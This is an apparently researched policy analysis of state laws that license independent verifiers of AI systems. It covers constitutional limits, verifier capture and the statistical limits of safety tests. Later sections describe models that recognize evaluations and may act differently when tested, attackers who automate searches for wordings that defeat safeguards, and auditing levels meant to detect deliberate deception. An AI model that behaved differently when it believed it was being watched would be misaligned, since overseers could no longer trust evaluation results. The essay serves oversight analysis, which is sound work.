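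FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC now reviews such expulsions before they take effect. In April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She found that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She also held that her court lacked jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial, which belongs in an appeals court, so that question is still open. In June, another federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but expressed doubts about trying such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). The jury-trial argument is less of a threat to IVOs because the state bills don't let them fine anyone.

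The federal doctrine mainly limits Congress, but a state law on IVOs must still satisfy the state's own constitution and the federal guarantee of due process. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court explained that the legislature must settle the fundamental policy questions and provide safeguards against abuse, but can leave the details to others. In *Gerawan Farming v. ALRB* (2017), the same court let a mediator propose binding terms for a farm labor contract, partly because a state board and the courts could review them.

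*Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971) is a closer match for the first version of SB 813. California had given timber owners and operators the leading role in writing logging rules, which the state forestry board then approved or rejected. A state appeals court struck down the system because it gave lawmaking power to people with a financial interest, without adequate standards or safeguards.

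The March 2025 version of SB 813 had some of the same faults. MROs would have filled in its vague standards, subject to the Attorney General's approval, and the resulting standards would have helped determine whether an injured person could sue. The state could have replied that MROs had to be independent of the AI industry, that the Attorney General could revoke their designations, and that developers chose to take part. But an injured person, like the pedestrian in the committee's example, would not have made that choice. A challenge on these grounds would have had a reasonable chance of success.

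The May 2025 version reduced the problem by having the Attorney General write minimum requirements and by weakening the legal protection. The January 2026 version may have revived the problem. According to the floor analysis on GovBuddy, that version let an IVO "adopt regulations as necessary," which sounds like a direct grant of lawmaking power. But it also let the new state commission write regulations, so the analysis may be wrong about which body received that power.

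Under the June and July 2026 versions, the commission would have adopted the safety standards itself, which is much safer constitutionally. The signed law raises few constitutional problems because an IVO can't impose binding rules or block a lawsuit.

Ohio courts would apply state doctrine to HB 628, but the bill is open to a similar challenge because it gives IVOs so much control over the standards that protect developers in court. The legislature could make the bill easier to defend by setting a minimum level of safety itself and requiring the Attorney General to approve important changes in advance, as the SEC does for most FINRA rules.

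## Capture and the problem of who pays the verifier

Even if a state writes careful safety standards itself, IVOs could still apply them badly. Under the state schemes, developers would generally choose and pay the IVOs that assess them, so an IVO that fails too many developers risks losing business. This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator or verifier serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Capture can also happen in a supervised membership body such as FINRA, but an IVO's clients can leave more easily than FINRA's members can.

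### How an IVO could come to serve its clients

In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 could start a "race to the bottom," because private certifiers that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards. Suppose the developer of the driving application asks two IVOs what they would test. One wants six months of trials at night and in the rain, while the other wants two weeks of simulations. If both certificates have the same legal effect, the developer has little reason to pick the stricter IVO, and in a voluntary scheme it can also reject both.

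The state can threaten to revoke a lenient IVO's license, but the threat is weaker when the IVO has fewer clients. Suppose an IVO has four clients that pay equal fees, and one will leave if it fails verification. Failing that client would cost the IVO a quarter of its income, while passing it would cost the IVO all its income if the state found out and revoked the license. The IVO therefore expects to lose more by being lenient only if the chance of getting caught and losing its license is above 25 percent. With ten clients, the threshold falls to 10 percent. With one client, the threat gives the IVO no financial reason to be strict, since failing the client would also cost it all its income. An IVO that specializes in frontier models might have only one or two clients.

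Lenient verification also attracts careless developers, which would probably avoid a rigorous IVO. Suppose an easy certificate costs $500,000 a year and gives full immunity. It would save $500,000 a year for a careful developer that expects to pay $1 million in annual damages, and $9.5 million for a careless one that expects to pay $10 million. A safe harbor can therefore appeal most to careless developers unless the IVO's checks are hard to pass.

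IVO staff may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that credit rating analysts inflated their ratings of companies that later hired them, relative to other agencies' ratings. AI developers and IVOs will recruit from the same small group of experts, so the temptation for IVO staff could be at least as strong.

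People also move in the other direction. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Such a move isn't evidence of capture, and someone who has worked inside a developer may know better than outsiders where its safety work is weak. It would be more worrying if that person held shares in the developer or planned to return to it.

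Finally, companies can shape the standards before anyone applies them. An honest IVO would then pass a dangerous system because the standard left out the danger. A voluntary scheme gives companies extra influence over the standards, since they can refuse to take part if they dislike one.

### When Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there must have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid the auditors.

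Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system was assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

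Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. In the repeat measurements, 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The difference held even among auditors who worked under both systems, so it was probably due more to their incentives than to their honesty or skill.

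Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This is a modest improvement, but the government had not changed the pollution limits.

The trial is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits, but it can't show which change fixed them, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A state that copied only one might get a much smaller benefit. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close plants that polluted too much. Under a voluntary AI scheme, a developer could stay out if it expected an honest auditor to fail it.

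Repeat measurements would also be harder for some AI assessments. A second team could rerun the driving application's simulated street crossings and compare the results. But if two teams search a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, one may find something the other missed even though both worked honestly, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of misconduct.

### A privacy seal that attracted less trustworthy websites

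TRUSTe, which the FTC accused in 2014 of skipping annual reviews, also sold privacy seals to ordinary websites. The economist Benjamin Edelman examined these seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using 2006 data on about half a million popular sites. He compared the list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that signed up at websites to see whether they sent spam and checked their downloads for unwanted software.

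About 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. Certified sites tend to be more commercial than others, but the gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

Edelman argued that TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly, so the seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. The pattern didn't appear with a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so it can't show that the seal made any site behave worse. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered different conduct from the privacy promises TRUSTe was supposed to check. But the study shows that a well-known certificate can be a warning sign when companies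 choose whether to apply.

TRUSTe was a nonprofit when Edelman collected his data and became a for-profit company only in 2008. Nonprofit status alone therefore offers little protection against lenient certification.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Later, 83 percent of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year were downgraded.

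The rating agencies would have made mistakes no matter who paid them, because their models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country. An earlier change in who paid for ratings gives clearer evidence of the effect of payment. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change and rose to match them afterward. The increase was concentrated among bonds that earned the agency higher fees or were of lower quality, where it had the most incentive to please the issuer.

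Regulators also used ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed and what some funds could buy, so a bank had a reason to want a high rating even if investors doubted it. Developers would have a similar reason to want a certificate that gives them immunity. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the easiest certificate to get would have given a developer as much protection as the hardest. Ohio's presumption has the same weakness for risks within the scope of the IVO's verification.

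The signed version of SB 813 creates a better incentive. An audit is only relevant evidence, so the injured person's lawyer can tell the jury that the auditor was lax. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has some reason to hire an auditor with a reputation for rigor. The incentive is probably weak, since most cases settle and a tough auditor may produce a damaging report.

### California's rules on payment and independence

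The first version of SB 813 did little about these problems. It required the Attorney General to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee found that it set no threshold for independence and listed no factors for judging it. Each organization would also have audited its own independence, so one that had become too close to its clients would have been responsible for reporting that itself.

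The May 2025 version would have required conflict-of-interest rules covering reports on board members and donors, and the disclosure of how much an organization earned from certification.

The enacted text on GovBuddy allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The Government Operations Agency must also consider whether the company controls the IVO and whether the IVO depends on the company for its operations or management.

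The ban usefully prevents bonuses for favorable reports, but an IVO can still have a financial reason to favor the developer. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $2 million a year and would normally keep it for five years. Even if the contract promises the same fee whatever the IVO finds, the IVO knows that a harsh first report could cost it the other $8 million. The law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client. The agency could add a limit to its criteria, because the law requires it to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment.

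AB 1405 has more detailed rules for registered auditors. The enacted text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct covered AI audits from January 1, 2029. An auditor can't examine its own work, so a company that designed a developer's testing procedure couldn't later audit that procedure. An auditor also can't have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.

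The enacted law has weaker rules on staff than an earlier version did. An auditor can't assign someone who had a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and people working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the company until the audit ends. The earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward. Under the enacted law, someone could finish a favorable audit and immediately apply for a job with the developer. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

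IVOs could fall outside many of these rules. AB 1405 mostly restricts auditors when they conduct covered AI audits, and an IVO that only tests models for dangerous capabilities might never conduct one. SB 813's general criteria would still apply, but neither law would clearly stop the IVO from having an employee test a model made by a company she left last month. The agency could close this gap by applying AB 1405's staff rules to every IVO.

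### Fathom as advocate and possible verifier

In 2025, Fathom sponsored SB 813 while considering itself a likely verifier. A group that helps design a licensing system and then applies for a license has a potential conflict of interest, because it might favor requirements it already meets or a generous safe harbor that would bring it more clients.

Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* describes the organization as a nonprofit funded by philanthropists and says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. This policy answers part of the concern by making it less likely that AI companies are paying for Fathom's advocacy. But the policy covers donations, not the fees an independent verification organization (IVO) would earn. If Fathom became an IVO and charged the developers it assessed, it would have the same conflict of interest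 as any other verifier.

Fathom also disputes the committee's prediction about competition. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that competing IVOs would drive "a race to the top on evaluations." Its 2025 design, *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, also relied on the state to license only independent organizations and revoke the licenses of negligent ones, much as in Dean Ball's plan.

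Competition could improve evaluations if the people choosing an IVO want to find faults. An insurer would, because it pays for accidents, and a hospital deciding which AI system to buy might too. But developers choose the IVOs under the state schemes, and some will care more about getting the certificate than about finding faults. Fathom's prediction depends on insurers, customers or courts being able to tell a rigorous IVO from a lenient one, and on developers losing something if they choose the lenient one. The evidence from Gujarat and bond ratings suggests that these conditions don't arise automatically.

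By June 2026, Fathom was criticizing a similar conflict in OpenAI's proposal. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that different organizations should build AI systems, test them and set the standards. It called OpenAI's proposal the weakest on this point because developers would hire their own auditors, without government licensing and rules on financial independence. SB 813 has a form of licensing and some independence rules, but the conflict remains because developers can still hire and pay the IVOs that test their systems.

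Fathom has other connections to the people putting the law into effect. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts California consulted on its November roadmap, is Fathom's senior adviser. Fathom lists Eticas, an AI auditing firm, as a partner, and the Assembly privacy committee recorded Eticas among SB 813's supporters in July 2026. None of this is improper, because few people understand AI verification, and many of them will know each other and believe in the system they hope to work in. But the agency may soon have to judge applicants whose advisers or partners helped shape the rules. It should require applicants to disclose those ties and bar anyone with such a tie from helping decide the application.

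### Industry's complaint about exclusion

In 2025, trade groups worried about too little industry involvement. TechNet told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that leaving out industry could prevent the development of practical standards. It warned that "overly academic" approaches might emphasize public disclosures and overlook companies' internal work, such as testing for risks and building safeguards into particular products. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern about applying requirements at scale and in many settings.

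There is a reasonable case for letting developers' engineers advise on verification standards. They could explain which changes to a system matter and how long the tests take. Without their advice, a standard might require a developer to repeat every safety test after every update, even though most updates couldn't affect the result. Such a standard could be expensive to follow and still miss the most important faults.

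Companies can give this advice without deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision Hadfield and Clark would leave to elected governments. For example, engineers can tell the state how reliably a driving application could detect pedestrians and what a better system would cost, and officials can then decide what rate of missed detections is acceptable.

The signed law largely addresses the complaint by guaranteeing engineers from competing AI companies a place in the agency's working groups. Competitors may expose a proposal that would help only one of them, but they are less likely to object to one that makes verification easier for them all. Consumer groups have no guaranteed seat, but the agency could easily balance the working groups by inviting them.

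According to MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813 and AB 1405. Both companies also backed Illinois's compulsory audits, so their support for the California laws isn't evidence of capture. It suggests that the largest developers don't expect them to be unworkable.

### What could make verifiers more independent

The table compares the main remedies in California's two laws and in Illinois's SB 315, as the Assembly privacy committee summarized that bill before the governor signed it.

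| Remedy | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer retains the auditor |
| Pooled funding | No, the developer may pay directly | None in the summary |
| Rotation of verifiers | No | None in the summary |
| Verifier liability | Ordinary injury law, plus possible referral of registered auditors to the Attorney General | None in the summary |
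| Inspection of verifiers | The agency may investigate complaints about registered auditors | State officials can read audit reports |
| Publication of findings | Not required | The developer must publish a summary |

Illinois also requires each audit report to disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest and its procedures for managing them. Connecticut's pilot relies mainly on annual reports and the threat of suspension. It has no dedicated funding, so developers will probably have to pay for their own verification.

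Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO. In a voluntary scheme, a developer would have to commit to participating before it learned which IVO it had drawn. Otherwise, it could withdraw whenever it drew a strict one. The state would also need several IVOs able to assess the same kind of system. Random assignment might work for chatbots sooner than for the most advanced models.

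Pooled funding keeps an IVO's income from depending on any one client. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government fund evaluators or arrange a pool to keep them financially independent of each developer. Developers could still pay through a levy. That would address a concern of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its work with AI companies to avoid subsidizing private actors. A pool wouldn't be enough if developers could still choose their IVOs, because they would then also decide which ones received the money.

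Rotation requires a company to change verifiers after a fixed period. An IVO that knows it will lose the client has less reason to please them, and the next IVO may discover what the first one missed. But each new IVO would have to learn how the developer's systems work, and more people would gain access to the developer's secrets. Gujarat's old system limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant, yet auditors still passed most of the plants that broke the particle limit.

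Verifier liability would make an IVO pay when its carelessness helped cause an injury. Congress tried something similar in 2010, when it repealed a rule that had shielded credit rating agencies from liability as experts for ratings used in certain securities filings. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in those filings. Federal rules required the ratings for some public offerings of asset-backed securities, so new offerings stalled, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission said it wouldn't enforce the requirement. A small IVO facing unlimited liability for a catastrophe might similarly refuse to work. A legislature could limit damages to several times the IVO's fee, which would still make a careless audit unprofitable if victims had a good chance of winning.

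Routine inspection of auditors is the remedy California could adopt most easily. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies. In 2023, its staff found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their conclusions in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The board selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower, but even an established profession needs checking. Under AB 1405, California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint, and must give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest removal. The law doesn't require routine inspections. A lenient audit may never lead to a complaint, because the public hasn't seen it and the developer is happy with the result.

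Publishing verifiers' findings would help guard against capture. AB 1405 requires an auditor to describe the audit's results, its limits, and any faults and possible fixes, but the report goes to the audited company. Illinois's public summaries are better, although each developer writes its own and could play down bad news. Anthropic's proposal would have evaluators publish their own reviews of developers' risk reports, with exceptions for confidential information. If California required the same of IVOs, customers and insurers could compare their work and more easily spot an IVO that never found anything wrong.

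## What tests and audits of an AI system can show

Better pay rules would make verifiers more honest, but an honest report can still be wrong about whether a system is safe. A report's value in court depends on what the verifier tried to find out. For the driving application, a verifier could check whether the developer followed its own procedures, whether the application passes specified tests, or whether it is safe enough for public streets. The evidence is usually strongest on procedures and weakest on overall safety.

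### Procedures, test results and safety

Suppose the developer's policy is to run 3,000 simulated street crossings before it releases an update. To check that it does, an auditor can read the logs, interview staff and repeat some of the runs. The developer could forge its records, but a careful auditor can usually find out what happened.

The auditor could also run the application through all the simulated crossings and report that it stopped every time. This is direct evidence of how the application behaves, but only for one version and under the conditions someone chose to simulate.

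To conclude that the application is safe enough, the auditor has to predict how it will perform in conditions nobody simulated. Someone also has to decide how many injuries are acceptable, which testing cannot determine.

A company with good procedures will probably make safer products, but there is little direct evidence of how much safer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed an assessment that covers both procedures and outcomes. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid. They didn't try to show that better procedures cause better outcomes, which they say would take long-term studies in several fields. A court that treats good procedures as evidence of a safe product is assuming this causal link.

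Kim and colleagues use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes and "assurance" for one that also covers the process behind them. SB 813 as signed uses "audit" in almost the opposite sense, since its "covered AI audit" examines internal controls. Jurors who hear that a developer was audited could easily think that someone tested the product.

The table shows what a verifier would have to establish under each scheme.

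| Scheme | What the verifier has to establish | Main kind of evidence | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | The developer takes heightened care, under a plan that keeps risk acceptable | Overall safety | Complete defense |
| Ohio HB 628 | The product meets targets that stand in for acceptable risk | Test results, treated as evidence of safety | Presumption against liability |
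| Connecticut pilot | The model meets targets based on the IVO's own acceptable levels of risk | Test results, treated as evidence of safety | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| SB 813, July 2026 | The system meets the law's minimum requirements or goes well beyond them | Procedures, test results and overall safety | Relevant evidence |
| SB 813 as signed | The company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law | Procedures | Relevant evidence |

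The two bills with the strongest protection rely on the conclusion that is hardest to establish. Ohio's bill tries to make this manageable by requiring "measurable outcome metrics that are reasonable proxies" for acceptable risk, so an IVO can measure those instead of safety itself. For example, failures in simulated crossings might be a proxy for deaths on the road. An applicant must also explain how it would check that its requirements work, but the bill doesn't specify how closely a proxy has to track real injuries.

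The first version of Connecticut's pilot was more ambitious and less clear. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) required an IVO's measurements to help determine whether its acceptable levels of risk "produce beneficial outcomes." An IVO can count accidents, but it would struggle to show that tolerating a certain number of them was beneficial.

California's signed law makes a more modest claim, but its evidence clause is very broad. Marked-up drafts on CalMatters show that the clause once covered only audits of the system or model itself. Legislators removed that limit, so an audit can count as relevant evidence even if the auditor never examined the system that caused the harm. The broader clause fits a law about internal controls, but in the pedestrian's case, the family's lawyer would need to make sure the jury knew the auditor had never run the driving application.

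### How much confidence an audit supports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether good or bad, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The paper's co-authors include Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about liability, and a member of Fathom's staff, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

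| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they could miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to several versions of a system and some internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
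| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access, internal records and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken procedures in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Possible by mid-2026 with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and major secret training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
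| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what a company tells them without checking it. Some other industries wouldn't call such a limited review an audit, though it is better than having companies assess themselves.

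The paper's sample audit conclusions are narrow. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor might confirm that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure. Even the samples for AAL-3 and AAL-4 concern matters such as secret training runs and compliance with agreed restrictions. None of the four is a finding that a system is safe, although elsewhere the paper describes a hypothetical auditor agreeing with a company that the risk from its models is currently low.

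An audit can also be accurate about what it examined but give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including some that only its staff or a few customers use, so an auditor might examine only the safest one. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests may cause harm once a developer connects it to tools that let it act on its own.

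The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) explains that developers sometimes hire outside testers only to add expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. Their work may improve safety, but a court shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation of the developer's claims.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose an IVO runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3,000</sup>, or about 0.001. The IVO can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails no more than about once in every 1,000 uses. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit on the failure rate.

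A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about a million times in a billion uses. The true failure rate could be far lower than one in 1,000, but 3,000 tests without a failure are too few to show that.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find no failures | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10,000 |
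| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

A system that fails once in 100,000 uses will almost always pass, and so will one that fails once in a million. To show with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million uses, the IVO would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

How much this matters depends on the harm. A chatbot that gives a clumsy answer once in 1,000 conversations is annoying. But if a fleet of self-driving cars meets 10,000 pedestrians a day in crosswalks, the cars could fail to stop ten times a day and still be within the same limit.

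The calculation also assumes that each test provides new information. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tests models with six wordings of each question but counts each question as one independent unit because the answers to its six wordings are related. If an IVO's 3,000 tests were 500 questions in six wordings each, and a model always gave the same answer to all six, the IVO would have only 500 independent results, and its limit would rise to about 1 failure in 167 uses. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, so the correct standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

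Many evaluators also use an AI model to judge the answers, and the judge can miss failures. If it misses half of them, a test that finds no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 500. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes correcting for this by measuring the judge's errors on a small set of examples and then setting a stricter passing mark. The correction reduces the risk of certifying an unreliable model, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

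### When users change or attack the system

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only if the tests are a random sample of how people will use the system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every five conversations with people in crisis, and never otherwise. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a crisis conversation, the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, and the chatbot has a 94 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The developer then markets it as a companion for lonely teenagers, and crisis conversations rise to 1 in 100. The chatbot hasn't changed, but its failure rate is now 1 in 500, twice the limit that the IVO reported.

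Random tests are a weaker guide to deliberate misuse because attackers look for failures. A safeguard might fail for only one in a million random wordings of a harmful request, so 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the weakness. But an attacker can automate the search for a wording that works, then reuse it and share it with others. The safeguard might then fail nearly every time those people make the request.

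Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards against determined attackers, not just ordinary users. This gives better evidence about misuse, but it doesn't show how often safeguards will fail in public use. If a skilled team fails to break a safeguard in three weeks, the independent verification organization (IVO) learns that breaking it would take that team more than three weeks, but not how long a larger or more talented team would need.

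### Whether tests measure the right thing

The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Assessors who find that a chatbot refuses to answer obviously harmful questions, for instance, may still know little about how it responds to a user whose delusions develop over a long conversation.

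A test's result can also change when someone changes a setting. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

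An IVO that tested the model only at its default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the problem, which would then have appeared if a business turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately in a small model, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products. But the result is a good reason for certificates to specify which settings the IVO tested.

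Test results become less reliable if models recognize tests and behave differently in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of tests and records of real use and asked them which was which. All twelve did much better than chance, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the study's three closed-model developers did better than that developer's older ones.

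Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize tests, but not whether recognizing a test changes their behavior. A model might behave unusually well because it recognizes a test, or unusually badly because nothing in the test has real consequences. The evidence on behavior is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that found little change in reasoning models' behavior when their output stated that they were in a test. In his own experiment, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much damage as the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

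Most good test results may still be accurate, but an IVO can't assume that they will hold in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. The evaluator was honest to decline, but an IVO whose client needs a certificate would have a financial reason to reach a conclusion anyway.

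### How soon results go out of date

An audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks," according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers update models, change their instructions and filters, and connect them to new tools. Each change can affect safety, even if the product's name stays the same.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large changes in the behavior of OpenAI's chatbots between mid-August and early October, even though the interface and the version name stayed the same. The same model also behaved very differently in the chat product and in the API, the connection that outside software uses. An IVO that tested only the API could therefore have misjudged what ordinary users saw.

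A test can reveal a dangerous fault in time to fix it, and the developer could agree not to change certain parts of the system without a new test. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is practically "for naught" because a company may deploy something different the next day. But a week-long test is not enough on its own to support a certificate that lasts a year.

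Customers can also make a result obsolete. Kaplan cites research showing that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, can weaken its safeguards even when the new data is harmless. A hospital that fine-tuned a certified model could weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

Ohio's bill partly deals with these changes, because an IVO's plan must require developers and deployers to disclose risks from fine-tuning. The Attorney General must also revoke an IVO's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. But suppose the developer of the driving application releases an update on Monday and promptly tells its IVO. On Friday, before the IVO can retest the application, a vehicle running the update kills the pedestrian. The developer would claim the presumption against liability because the application was still officially verified. The family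 could reply that nobody had verified the updated version. The bill doesn't clearly settle this dispute.

California's signed law sets no expiration date for audits offered as evidence. An earlier draft would have required officials to consider whether an independent verification organization could determine when a system needs continued monitoring or periodic reassessment, but legislators dropped that requirement. A jury can still give an old audit less weight.

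Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification," in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on and automatically becomes invalid when an important one changes. A certificate for the driving application might list the software version, the cameras and the cities where it can operate. This is better than certifying for a fixed term, though experts haven't yet agreed on which changes are large enough to require a new audit.

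### Whether certification should wait for better science

The case for waiting is that a weak certificate can be worse than none. Customers may trust a certified product too much, and developers may design their systems to pass the tests. If the certificate also blocks lawsuits, injured people bear the losses when immature testing methods miss a flaw. Once developers and IVOs have invested in a set of tests, they may resist replacing them with better ones.

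One argument against waiting is that auditors improve by doing audits. Another is that without outside checks, the public has to rely mostly on what developers say about themselves. Even an auditor who can't prove that a system is safe can discover that a company skipped its own tests or ignored an obvious fault. Researchers may also never agree that the science is good enough, while companies keep releasing more capable systems.

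Financial audits were in use long before today's standards and oversight existed. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but hadn't inspected the warehouses, which professional standards didn't require. The profession tightened its standards the next year, but Congress didn't create a board to oversee the auditors of public companies until 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

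This history is a reason to start verifying AI developers early, but not to give them immunity early. Companies could still be sued over false accounts after a clean audit, and investors could sometimes sue the auditors too, which gave both companies and auditors a reason to improve.

AI is also harder to audit than a warehouse, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Financial auditors mostly check claims about a period that has already ended, whereas a safety certificate is useful mainly as a prediction about software that may soon change. Product testing is less affected by this problem because a factory can make thousands of toasters nearly identical to the one the laboratory tested.

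It is probably best to begin audits now but limit their legal effect. An AAL-1 review can be useful evidence if the jury learns which version the auditor tested, when, with what settings and with how much help from the developer. The injured person's lawyer can then explain what the auditor missed.

A certificate that gives immunity needs much stronger proof behind it than one that serves only as evidence, because an injured person can't challenge it if it's mistaken. Suppose 80 of 100 AI systems are safe enough and 20 aren't, and an IVO correctly passes 72 of the safe ones. If it also passes 2 of the unsafe ones, fewer than 3 percent of certified systems are unsafe. If weak tests let 10 unsafe systems through, the share rises to about 12 percent. People harmed by those 10 systems could still win in court if the certificate were only evidence, but immunity would block their claims even if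 the fault later looked clear.

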